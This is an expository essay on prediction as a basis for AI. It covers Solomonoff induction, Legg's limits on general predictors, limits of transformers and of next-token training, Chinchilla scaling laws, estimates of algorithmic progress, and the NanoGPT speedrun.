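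For example, suppose the predictor estimates the probability of a 1 as (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of symbols so far + 2), which is a sensible rule for a bent coin. At the start this gives one half, a tie, and we break ties by writing 1. The estimate rises to 2/3, so we write 0, the less likely symbol. The estimate returns to one half, so we write 1, then it rises to 3/5 and we write 0. The sequence continues as 101010 forever, and the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol even though the pattern is simple.

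A stronger predictor would learn to alternate, but the same procedure would produce a different sequence that this predictor predicts incorrectly. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) reports Dawid's conclusion in terms of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which he forecasts a 70% chance. On the constructed sequence, whenever the predictor gives a symbol a probability above one half, that symbol does not appear next.

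The construction requires running the predictor, so it cannot defeat Solomonoff's ideal, which nobody can run. So the ideal can succeed on every computable sequence only because it is uncomputable. According to *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg concluded in 2018 that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties.

In practice, this matters more when the data come from an opponent in a game, who might consult our predictor and do the opposite, than when they come from sources that don't react to it, such as weather or English text. A player with an exact copy of the penny-matching machine, for example, could have won every round.

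### Legg's theorems

Legg asked whether a simple program could at least learn all the simple sequences. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time and data that takes. He proved that a predictor which learns every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least about n.

The proof uses the sequence that defeats the predictor. The predictor plus a few lines of code that reverse its output can generate this sequence, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor's complexity were much less than n, this sequence would be among those the predictor has to learn, but it gets every symbol wrong.

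Predictors of about that complexity do exist. If we know exactly how many programs of up to n bits go on printing forever, we can run all programs of up to n bits until that many of them have printed enough symbols, ignore the rest, and follow one that matches the data. This predictor eventually stops making mistakes. The number of programs that print forever takes about n bits to write down, which accounts for nearly all the predictor's complexity, but no general method can compute that number.

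Legg's other main theorem shows that, for large n, a given formal system of mathematics cannot prove that any particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, even though such predictors exist. If it could, a program could search through the system's proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. The program would be short because, apart from a fixed part, it would contain only the number n, which takes roughly log n bits. It would therefore be a short description of the predictor. For large n, this contradicts the previous theorem, by which such a predictor has no description much shorter than n bits. Legg estimates that this limit begins at a complexity of only around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

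He argues that no elegant, computable and highly general theory of prediction exists, and that beyond some point researchers must develop general prediction algorithms mainly by experiment. He extends both results to reinforcement learning, since an agent that learns from rewards has to predict them, and concludes that researchers cannot discover extremely powerful algorithms there through mathematics either.

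The theorems are sound, but the conclusion about AI depends on whether anyone needs to predict the sequences that require complex predictors. Legg's own paper contains the best reason to doubt that anyone does. He describes a simple predictor that, after n symbols, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next symbol using the first program whose output matches the sequence so far. It learns to predict every sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol within 2^n steps, for all large enough n. For the hundredth symbol, that many steps would take about 40,000 years on a computer that does a billion billion steps per second. So a sequence can require a complex predictor only if it is practically impossible to compute, and nobody is likely to record data from such a source. A simple predictor is therefore general enough, in Legg's sense, for any data we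 might meet.

That predictor is useless for a different reason, because at the hundredth symbol it would run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each. The theorems therefore don't settle how well a predictor can do in practice, when both it and the source have limited time. Legg says that limiting only the source makes long-run learning trivial. He suggests limiting both and asking how fast the predictor learns, which he expects to be much harder to analyse. One negative result carries over to limited time. Generating the opposite of each prediction takes almost no extra work, so any predictor, however fast, fails on some sequence that takes little more computation to generate than the predictor takes to run.

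The unprovability theorem is also a weak reason to think AI must be experimental. It rules out proofs that a predictor will learn *every* sequence up to a certain complexity, which is far more than a useful system has to do. A proof of good performance on a narrower class of sources could still exist, and engineers can use a system without any such proof. A complexity of 1,000 bits doesn't imply much engineering either, since people write longer programs every day. Legg's construction is difficult because the bits have to encode a number that nobody knows how to find.

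### Training a network on random programs

Nobody can compute M, but sampling from it is easier, because it only requires running random programs and recording their output. Grau-Moya and colleagues used such samples to train neural networks to approximate M. They ran one random program after another and trained the network to predict each program's output, using log loss. A network that minimises its average loss on this data has to predict as M would, by inferring from the start of each sequence what kind of program is producing it.

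The team had to limit program length, number of steps and output length, so the target is a computable version of M that approaches M as the limits rise. Most random programs are also uninteresting. Changing how they sampled programs gave 137 times as many interesting ones, and they proved that the target stays universal after such a change, under mild conditions. Their proof that training reaches the target assumes that the network can represent it and that training can find it, and they call these assumptions unrealistic.

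The experiments compared transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads a sequence one step at a time. Larger networks predicted better, and large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other prediction tasks. The clearest evidence comes from a narrower class of sources, in which the probability of the next symbol depends on a varying number of recent symbols. An efficient algorithm, context tree weighting, computes the best possible predictions for these sources, and the largest networks of both types matched it on sequences of 256 symbols. Ordinary training can therefore produce something very close to an ideal weighted vote when the class of sources is small enough. The best predictions for the random programs are impractical to compute, so it is harder to tell how close the networks came.

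Even a network very close to the ideal on average can fail badly on a particular source. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor whose expected total log loss, in a weighted average over all sources, is at most η bits above the ideal. They prove that its extra squared error, averaged in the same way, is at most on the order of η. But on a single source of complexity K, the extra error can be on the order of η · 2^K.

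For example, suppose one source always begins with a certain string, to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of 2^−20, about one in a million. Now suppose we change the predictor so that, after this string, it gives 0 and 1 equal probability for the next 10,000 symbols. Each changed prediction raises the loss by at most one bit, and the string appears only about one time in a million, so the average total loss rises by less than 0.01 bits. But on that source, the changed predictor does no better than chance for 10,000 symbols in a row.

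Li and Teng think this helps to explain why language models can do well on benchmarks and poorly in rare situations. The theorem shows that such failures are compatible with an almost perfect average score, but not that trained networks fail in this way, since a network that has learned a general rule may apply it correctly to cases that were rare in its training data. Even so, a single average loss is seriously limited as a measure of general ability, because a model can learn almost nothing about a source with little weight in the average without a visible effect on its score.

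They also prove a limit on the damage. If every source's weight in use is at most C times its weight in training, the average error is of the order of log C + C · η. Developers can therefore limit the error on a rare but important kind of task by adding more examples of it to the training data, but somebody again has to choose the mixture.

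## The objection that the learning algorithm is the hard part

Tyler's time limit made the ideal predictor computable but left it far too slow to use, and his critics on LessWrong thought the real problem was making it fast enough. Tyler had described compression as "just" another computer science problem, like searching or sorting. One commenter replied that a usable compressor has to skip almost all possible programs, so somebody must decide which ones it can safely skip. That takes insight into the patterns in real data, and finding those patterns is the job Tyler wanted to automate.

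The compression program gzip, for example, looks for repeated strings because the inventors of its method knew that files often contain them. It does this with any file, but it cannot detect the rule behind a table of square numbers.

A second commenter agreed that excellent compression requires intelligence. A random list of words has a higher entropy than a list of grammatical sentences, which has a higher entropy than text that makes sense, so the best possible compressor for Wikipedia would have to exploit meaning. But the commenter doubted that improving existing compressors was a good way to build one, because they had not made full use even of grammar. Some unknown ingredient ("and here magic happens", in the commenter's words) might make a tool much better, but working on the tool wouldn't necessarily reveal the ingredient. In another thread, someone gave the example of Huffman coding,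 a method from 1952 that makes files smaller by giving common symbols shorter codes, but doesn't bring anyone closer to general intelligence.

Tyler replied that general-purpose compressors already work on many kinds of data that their programmers never saw. He thought they could do this because simple patterns, meaning sequences that a short program could generate, turn up unusually often in the world. A compressor biased towards simple explanations would then need few other built-in assumptions.

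The first commenter objected that a compressor can do well on some data only by doing worse on other data. Counting files confirms this. Files of a given length outnumber files at least ten bits shorter by more than 512 to 1, so a lossless compressor can save ten bits or more on fewer than one in 512 of them. Tyler didn't mind doing badly on the rest, because they were close to random and most intelligent agents wouldn't care to find patterns in them. The commenter answered that they look random only to compressors designed for the data we usually meet.

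Tyler also said that he had never proposed trying programs one by one as a practical method, which is fair. But the commenter wanted to know how to find the simple pattern in a particular file, and a preference for simple patterns doesn't provide a method for finding it.

Later events gave each side some support. The second commenter had suggested machine translation as a better route than compression to a machine that understands English. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which later became the standard network for predicting text, in a paper about machine translation. The missing ingredient therefore came from outside the compression contests, but it still came from work on prediction, because the Google team trained the network to predict the next token of each translation.

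### A simple source that nobody can predict

Cryptography makes precise the claim that data can look random and still have a simple source. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) defines a program as distinguishing the generator if it responds noticeably differently to the generator's output than to truly random bits. The generator is secure if no efficient program can do this.

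Suppose the seed has 128 bits and the output has a billion. Anyone who knows the seed can print the whole output within seconds. The generator's code and the seed together form a short description of the output. If the code takes 10,000 bits, the ideal predictor loses roughly 10,128 bits in total and then predicts nearly every bit correctly.

If the generator is secure, an efficient predictor can do no better than chance. Suppose one guessed 51% of the bits correctly. Over 100,000 bits, it would make about 1,000 more correct guesses than it would on coin flips, where luck rarely changes the count by more than about 300. Counting its correct guesses would therefore distinguish the generator's output from coin flips, which no efficient program can do if the generator is secure. So an efficient predictor loses about a billion bits on the same data.

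Trying every seed would work, but there are about 3.4 × 10^38 of them, and a computer that tested a billion billion per second would need about 11 trillion years. More data would not help, because the first few hundred bits of output are already enough to identify the seed.

According to *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings* (2026), a machine that could look up which strings are random could break any computable pseudorandom generator. The paper counts a string as random if its shortest program is about as long as the string itself, and a generator's long outputs all have short programs. No computer can list the random strings, for the same reason that none can run the ideal predictor.

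Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is probably an example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a converse result by Hirahara and Nanashima, who showed that sequences from any time-limited process are learnable under certain assumptions, the most important being that one-way functions do not exist. Most computer scientists believe that one-way functions do exist, and the security of online banking depends on them.

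If they are right, a preference for short programs is not enough for good prediction, because no efficient method can find the best program for this data, even though that program is short and fast.

### What a transformer can compute in one step

Designers of practical predictors choose a form of model, and training adjusts its parameters rather than searching through programs. The form therefore determines which patterns the model can represent. A transformer, for example, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but the number of sequential steps doesn't grow with the length of the input.

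A person tracking five cups from a known order through a list of shuffles, each of which rearranges all five, would follow one shuffle at a time. It is faster to combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so that 1,000 shuffles take only ten rounds. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, cites a proof that transformers can imitate machines with limited memory, such as one that tracks the cups, with surprisingly few layers. But a million shuffles take twenty rounds, and a fixed number of layers will be too few for this method if the list is long enough. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal have shown that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. Most complexity theorists believe that such circuits cannot solve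 the cup problem for lists of every length.

Writing down intermediate steps removes this limit. If the model writes the order of the cups after each shuffle, every new line depends only on the previous line and one shuffle. Each written token becomes part of the input, so the model gets another pass through its layers for every token it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that, with enough written steps, a transformer can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, meaning a time limited by some fixed power of the input's length.

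These results concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters. They don't show that training would find those parameters.

### Data that spell out the steps

Malach studied what models can learn through training, and used a very weak one to show how much the written steps contribute. The model, a linear predictor, multiplies each earlier symbol by a weight, adds up the results and picks the symbol with the highest total. It cannot determine whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. But it can if the training data include a third bit, c, before the answer, where c is 1 if both a and b are 1 and 0 otherwise. One linear rule produces c by checking whether a + b is above 1.5, and a second gets the answer by checking whether a + b − 2c is above 0.5.

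Any computer calculation can be broken down into a chain of simple steps. Malach proved that for every function a computer can calculate efficiently, a linear next-token predictor can learn to approximate it from some set of training texts. These texts record the intermediate steps, and their length grows polynomially with the calculation's running time. He concludes that if some computer program would be generally intelligent, training a simple predictor on suitable data could in theory produce general intelligence.

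Most of the difficulty is in getting "suitable data". In the proof, the texts come from a model that already does the calculation, so anyone taking this route to general intelligence would need an intelligent program first. Malach acknowledges that the complexity of learning did not "magically 'disappear'", and that texts with such long chains of steps may be hard or impossible to get. He proposes measuring this difficulty by the number of intermediate tokens a learner needs, which he calls length complexity.

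Malach illustrates this with the parity problem. Somebody secretly chooses some of the positions in a list of 30 bits, and each list is labelled by whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd. There are about a billion possible choices, and any two give the same label on exactly half of all lists. A guess that is wrong about one position therefore does no better than a guess that is wrong about all of them. This makes the problem hard for gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, which makes many small changes to the parameters, each in the direction that lowers the loss. Malach reports that the number of training steps its variants need grows exponentially with the length of the list. With written intermediate steps, a linear predictor can learn the rule efficiently, and the number of written steps only has to grow with the logarithm of the list's length. A more powerful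 model can manage with fewer written steps, but the computation needed to train it rises steeply.

A different learning algorithm solves the problem without any written steps. Each labelled list is an equation about which positions count, and about 40 random lists are almost always enough to find the answer by eliminating variables, as in school algebra. A computer does this in a fraction of a second. Both learners have the same data and the same score, so the entire difference comes from the algorithm. (If some of the labels are wrong, elimination fails too, and nobody knows an efficient method.)

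Malach's experiments also show how much work can go into the data. He trained a fairly simple network to multiply two four-digit numbers. It had no attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that picks out relevant earlier tokens. It got 96.9% of the answers exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4 in an earlier test. But his training texts set out the whole multiplication method step by step, padded some numbers with zeros, and used special tokens for pairs of digits such as "3×5".

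Malach takes this as evidence that much of the power of language models comes from next-token training on good data rather than from a particular architecture. The result is equally good evidence that someone who knows how to multiply can write the method into the data. The architecture may still matter, since a transformer trained on the same kind of texts got only 72% of individual digits right, compared with 99.5% for the simpler network. But the transformer had less than a tenth as many parameters.

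Some tasks need much less preparation. Malach also trained an almost purely linear model on simple children's stories. It often wrote grammatical sentences, but they did not always make sense. In one story, a tired girl hears a noise that turns out to be "a nearby tree".

### A path that training fails to find

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that is easy to solve but standard training fails to teach. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and each stop is labelled with a number. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, along with the centre and a goal, which is the last stop on one of the paths. It must then list the stops from the centre to the goal. The easy method is to work backwards from the goal, because only one connection leads into each stop.

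In standard training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, even if it predicted them wrongly. When it predicts the third stop, its input already contains the second, so it can look up the connection that starts there. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. Looking up the next connection works for every stop except the first, because several connections leave the centre.

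The model could find the first stop by working backwards from the goal. But once it has learned to look up the other stops, only the first still produces any loss, and a partly correct method doesn't reduce that loss. If working backwards takes five operations and training has to pick each one from ten candidates, there are 100,000 combinations, and only one reliably gives the right first stop.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent type of network, on up to 200,000 examples until the models fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the models found the right path about as often as chance, or about one time in five when there were five paths. To check the explanation, the researchers gave the models a randomly chosen first stop. In nearly all settings, the models then followed the path from there to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

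Log loss ranks the predictors correctly in this task. A perfect path-finder has a loss of zero, while a predictor that guesses the first stop and looks up the rest loses log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, on each graph with five paths. The result supports Tyler's critics, because the learning algorithm doesn't get from the second predictor to the first even though the goal is clear, the score is accurate and the solution is simple.

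A more familiar criticism of language models is that their errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing at least one mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a model that makes these errors may still have learned a good plan, which software could recover by checking the answer and backtracking. They argue that such software can't recover a plan the model never learned. On these small graphs, though, a program could try every path until one reaches the goal.

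They tested two remedies. The first replaces the true earlier tokens with identical placeholders, so the model has to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, and in the run they examined, the model learned the later stops first, which suggests it was working backwards. In most cases, however, the models could not fit even the training examples. The second remedy trains the model to write the path in reverse, starting from the goal. This worked much better, even for models with no earlier training, but someone must already know which direction is easy.

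The success of reversal fits Malach's theorem. The reversed path is the missing list of intermediate steps, and a model that wrote it out before answering would not have to guess the first stop. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with novels. An author may plan the backstory before writing the opening conflict, and a model might learn to continue such a plot without learning to plan it, but they have not tested this. Their experiments show a weakness in a training method, but the largest transformer they used was a version of GPT-2 with under a billion parameters, so the results don't show a limit on what current systems can do.

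### Ordinary data and generic training

Tyler's defenders can reply that real data, such as weather or birdsong, are rarely as hard to predict as the output of a pseudorandom generator, which cryptographers design to defeat prediction. People can't predict a secure generator's output either, so a machine that fails to do so may still be as generally intelligent as a person.

Some useful data do come from opponents. Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* studies prediction as a game between intelligent agents and finds that it becomes an arms race in computing resources. Poker and financial markets are partly like this. Ordinary text also contains the results of long calculations without the steps. For example, a text might print a 600-digit number followed by its two prime factors, and predicting the factors would mean factoring the number. But such passages are rare, and a predictor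 can fail on all of them with almost no effect on its average loss. The path-finding task is harder to dismiss, because training can fail on it even when nobody hides anything.

Another reply is that generic training has found a great deal of structure that nobody programmed. The best-known argument for relying on such methods is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. Sutton writes that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, he says, but general methods that could use ever more computing power, mainly search and learning, later did better. He recommends building in the ability to discover things rather than what people have already discovered.

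Language models learn French grammar even though nobody wrote its rules into them. The networks that matched context tree weighting weren't programmed with that algorithm either. So the first commenter was wrong if they meant that a programmer must supply every regularity a compressor uses. Training can find many of these regularities, and for human language it finds far more than anyone has managed to write down.

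But Sutton's lesson is mostly about what to leave out, and it doesn't identify the learning method that will work. Even his examples kept some built-in structure, such as the convolution in modern vision networks, which applies the same pattern detector to every part of a picture. More computing power is also a poor substitute for the right algorithm in the parity problem, where each extra bit roughly doubles the work for gradient descent. Sutton's argument is for search and learning in general, so it gives no reason to choose prediction as the learning task.

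### Short algorithms that are hard to find

Defenders can also point out that the learning algorithm turned out to be short. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a public program for training language models, has about 300 lines that define the network and about 300 that train it. It can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2 in about four days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The program relies on PyTorch, a much larger software library, but PyTorch supplies general mathematical tools and no knowledge of English.

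A short algorithm can still be hard to find. A 128-bit seed is only as long as 16 characters of text, yet nobody can find it by searching. Six hundred lines of code contain far more than 128 bits, so nobody could have found them by trying programs at random. We can therefore infer little from their length about how much work it took to discover them.

The difficulty depends much more on whether a partly correct solution scores better than a completely wrong one. A seed with 127 correct bits produces output no more useful than a random seed's, so researchers can't approach the right seed gradually. With many improvements to learning algorithms, a slightly better network often predicts slightly better, so researchers can keep the change and look for another. Tyler's measurable score is most useful in such cases, because people can use it to make progress before they know what the finished algorithm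 will look like.

The score gives much less guidance when an improvement works only when all its parts are in place. Someone who kept adjusting gradient descent on the parity problem might never discover how to solve it by eliminating variables, because the score could stay at chance until the new method was complete.

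## How much engineering it has taken to lower the prediction loss

In 1948, three years before his guessing experiment, Shannon produced imitation English by picking each word at random according to how often it follows the word before. One sample starts "The head and in frontal attack on an English writer", which makes sense for only a few words at a time. A modern language model also gives a probability to everything that could come next, and researchers score it with the same logarithm Shannon used. Because the objective has barely changed, the fall in the loss since then measures the effect of new kinds of model, better training procedures, more data and far more computing power.

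### From counting words to transformers

For decades, the standard predictors of text were n-gram models, which count how often each word follows the previous few. A five-gram model predicts each word from the previous four. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible five-word sequences, so nearly all of them are missing from any training text. A model that gave those sequences a probability of zero would have an infinite loss as soon as one appeared in new text. Much of the engineering therefore went into smoothing, which estimates the probability of an unseen sequence from the counts of shorter ones.

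An n-gram model treats each word as a separate label, so counts for "the cat slept" don't help it predict "the dog slept". Neural networks represent each word as a list of numbers, and training gives similar lists to words that people use in similar ways. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs keep a running summary of the text so far, whereas transformers can use each earlier word directly.

Researchers tested all three kinds on the Penn Treebank, about a million words from the Wall Street Journal with a vocabulary of 10,000. A model that gave every word the same probability would lose 13.3 bits per word. The last column of the table converts each loss into the number of equally likely words that would produce it.

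| Model | Year | Training text | Loss (bits per word) | Equally likely words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed five-gram | 2012 | Treebank | 7.14 | 141 |
| Simple recurrent network | 2012 | Treebank | 6.96 | 125 |
| LSTM | 2014 | Treebank | 6.29 | 78 |
| LSTM with better protection against memorising | 2017 | Treebank | 5.84 | 57 |
| Transformer-XL | 2019 | Treebank | 5.77 | 54.5 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Web pages | 5.16 | 35.8 |
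| GPT-3 | 2020 | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 4.36 | 20.5 |

Tomáš Mikolov and Geoffrey Zweig reported the first two results, and OpenAI reported the last two for its own models. The GPT-2 and GPT-3 results aren't directly comparable with the others, because these two models were trained on far more text but not on the Treebank's odd formatting.

Trained on only the Treebank's million words, the transformer beat the best LSTM by 0.07 bits. GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 by more than ten times as much. The two have almost the same design, but GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters and was trained on much more text. Someone who looked only at the Treebank results in 2019 could reasonably have concluded that transformers made little difference.

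### What ten times the computation buys

Researchers use a scaling law to predict how much the loss will fall when they train a larger model on more data. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. Their formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

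where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It isn't necessarily the entropy of the text, because a different kind of model might get below it. The training computation is about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, since each token takes about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to adjust the model.

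*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) recovered the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published constants did not fit the data. The program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early, and rounding the results made the fit worse. The second row below gives the corrected constants, with losses in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits).

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
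|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 |

The difference affects how best to divide a fixed amount of computation, C, between parameters, N, and training tokens. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for the lowest loss, N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). For the computation used to train Chinchilla, the constants as first published give about 32 billion parameters and 3.0 trillion tokens. The corrected ones give 73 billion and 1.3 trillion, very close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that Hoffmann and colleagues chose using their other two methods.

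For Chinchilla itself, the corrected formula gives

1.817 + 0.081 + 0.075 = 1.974 nats per token, or 2.85 bits.

Suppose we have ten times as much computation and multiply both the model and the data by √10, to about 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss is then

1.817 + 0.055 + 0.049 = 1.921 nats.

Ten times the computation lowers the loss by 2.7%, which raises the probability of the correct token by about 5% on average. This small reduction is a third of the loss above E. Another tenfold increase would remove about a third of what is left, so each step takes ten times as much computation as the one before and lowers the loss by less.

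Dividing the same amount of computation better between parameters and training tokens can lower the loss. Gopher, an earlier model from the same company, had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 2.000 nats, although it used 86% as much computation as Chinchilla. A model with better proportions could reach that loss with about half of Gopher's computation. Earlier advice had favoured very large models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this partly to researchers at OpenAI inferring the best proportions from the early stages of training runs.

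Chinchilla's proportions, about 20 tokens per parameter, are best only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out that developers often train a smaller model for much longer because it will be cheaper to run. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the proportions still held for their original purpose when researchers varied the assumptions behind them.

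The exact formula is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one in which model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, it predicted the loss of larger models with about a third of the Chinchilla formula's error, but when both formulas were extrapolated much further, their errors were nearly the same. Forecasts for models hundreds of times larger than those used to fit the formula therefore need wide margins of error.

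### How much computation better methods save

More computation and better methods both lower the loss, so researchers measure progress in methods by how much less computation a newer method needs to reach the same loss. A method that needs a quarter of the computation is a fourfold gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on the Penn Treebank and another shared test set, and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year of publication. It estimates that the computation needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months, which is a gain of about 2.8 times per year. It also found that growth in computing power contributed more to the fall in the loss than better methods did.

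They also calculated that the gain from Chinchilla's proportions alone increased with model size, from 1.75 times for models the size of GPT-2 to 4 times for models the size of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this dependence on scale changes the estimate. The earlier work implied a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from small models one at a time and could explain less than a factor of 10 of that gain. Innovations they did not test, whose effects they estimated from other papers, added less than another factor of 10. They then compared LSTMs with transformers at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grows with computation.

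An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose avoidable loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05 for LSTMs and C^−0.06 for transformers, and the two are equal at some small budget. To match the loss of a transformer trained with a million times that budget, an LSTM would need 16 times as much computation as the transformer. The gain grows from 1 to 16 because of the larger budget alone, without any improvement to the transformer.

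Gundlach and colleagues extended these measurements to the largest models and accounted for a gain of 6,930 times. Most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers and from Chinchilla's rebalancing of model size and data. They note that the computation used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 per year, and suggest that what looks like a steady stream of inventions may largely be a few old ones becoming more useful as computation grew. Their evidence is an extrapolation, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much computation as a 2023 language model, but it fits the small difference between LSTMs and transformers on the Penn Treebank.

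On this account, few ideas made a big difference, but making training possible at that scale may still have taken a lot of engineering. For example, methods for moving data between thousands of chips may hardly change the number of arithmetic operations needed to reach a given loss, so they count for little in such estimates. Without them, though, nobody could have trained the large models on which the transformer's advantage is greatest.

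### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan set up in 2024, measures some of this engineering more directly. Contestants train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on unseen web text is at most 3.28 nats per token, and the fastest training run wins. At that loss, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 3.8% on average. According to the project's rules, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, contestants may change almost anything except the training and test text, but they must repeat the run enough times to show that the result is unlikely to be luck.

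| Date | Time | Change behind this record |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 |
| June 2024 | 31.4 minutes | Better learning rate and a newer way to represent word order |
| October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | A new optimiser, Muon |
| November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | A faster library for attention, with much longer context |
| January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | Smaller batches of text |
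| March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | The 77th record |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | A learned correction to attention |
| June 2026 | 77.5 seconds | Changes found by an automated system |

The latest run is about 35 times as fast as the first. By early 2025, the models needed 0.73 billion tokens to reach the target, down from 10 billion, so most of the speedup by then came from learning more from each token.

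Muon is the optimiser, the part of the program that turns errors into changes to the parameters. In ordinary training, a few strong patterns tend to dominate each change. Muon rescales the change so that weaker patterns have about as much influence, which cuts the amount of text needed by about a third. It reduced the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, and developers have since used it to train much larger models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The library that arrived in November 2024 cut the time by a larger share, 30%, but the contestant's work was mostly adopting software that others had written.

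METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, classified the first 77 records with help from an AI system. Each improvement multiplies the effect of the others, so the total speed-up of 31 times is the product of a factor of 6.7 from techniques that contestants took directly from papers or software libraries, 3.0 from techniques they adapted, and 1.6 from ideas that originated in the contest. Relatively simple changes, such as adjusting a setting or upgrading a library, and moderately difficult ones together account for about 21 of the 31 times. A fixed target was therefore very effective at getting people to collect and combine existing ideas. New ideas became more common later, when contestants had used up more of the published techniques, and a third of the records after January 2025 relied on an invention.

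Later improvements were also much smaller. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes that helped cut the time from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in 2025, and estimates that each saved between half a second and four seconds.

The list of records leaves out the failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), by one of the three students behind the May 2026 record, describes some of them. The students worked on a couple of dozen versions of the program, and about a third of their ideas failed in the first test run. One idea made training 13 seconds faster but missed the target loss by 0.04 nats. Another let the network learn a setting that people had chosen by hand, but within 200 steps training had brought it back to roughly its original value. Several ideas saved work at each step, but preparing the new program to run took more time than they saved.

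The successful change takes about 15 lines of code. When a transformer combines information from earlier words, its output partly repeats what it already has about the current word. The students subtracted the repeated part. Subtracting all of it in three of the deeper layers narrowly missed the target, so they added adjustable numbers that let each part of those layers learn how much to subtract. They then extended the change to six layers, with 36 of these numbers in all. The lower loss let them cut the training schedule from 1,440 steps to 1,410, which saved 0.6 seconds. djdumpling explains that replacing an existing part is harder than adding a new one, because the replacement has to beat something that skilled people have tuned for months.

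It is uncertain how much of this carries over to larger models. An early version of the speedrun program, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the largest GPT-2 on a multiple-choice test for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's version. But Jordan expects that some of the techniques won't work at larger scale. None of the techniques clearly has an advantage that grows with scale, as the advantage of transformers over LSTMs does, according to *measuring the dark energy of ai progress*, a later post by one of the researchers behind *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

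That post uses the speedrun and Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 to estimate progress since 2019. For small models with fixed data, the computation needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 per year, compared with Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.8. Part of the gap may come from data. GPT-2's original training repeated the same text many times, while later developers got similar test results from far fewer tokens by training once on better-selected text. Including such gains raises the post's estimate to a factor of about 2.2 per year, but they are hard to measure because they depend on the test, which the better data may simply resemble more closely.

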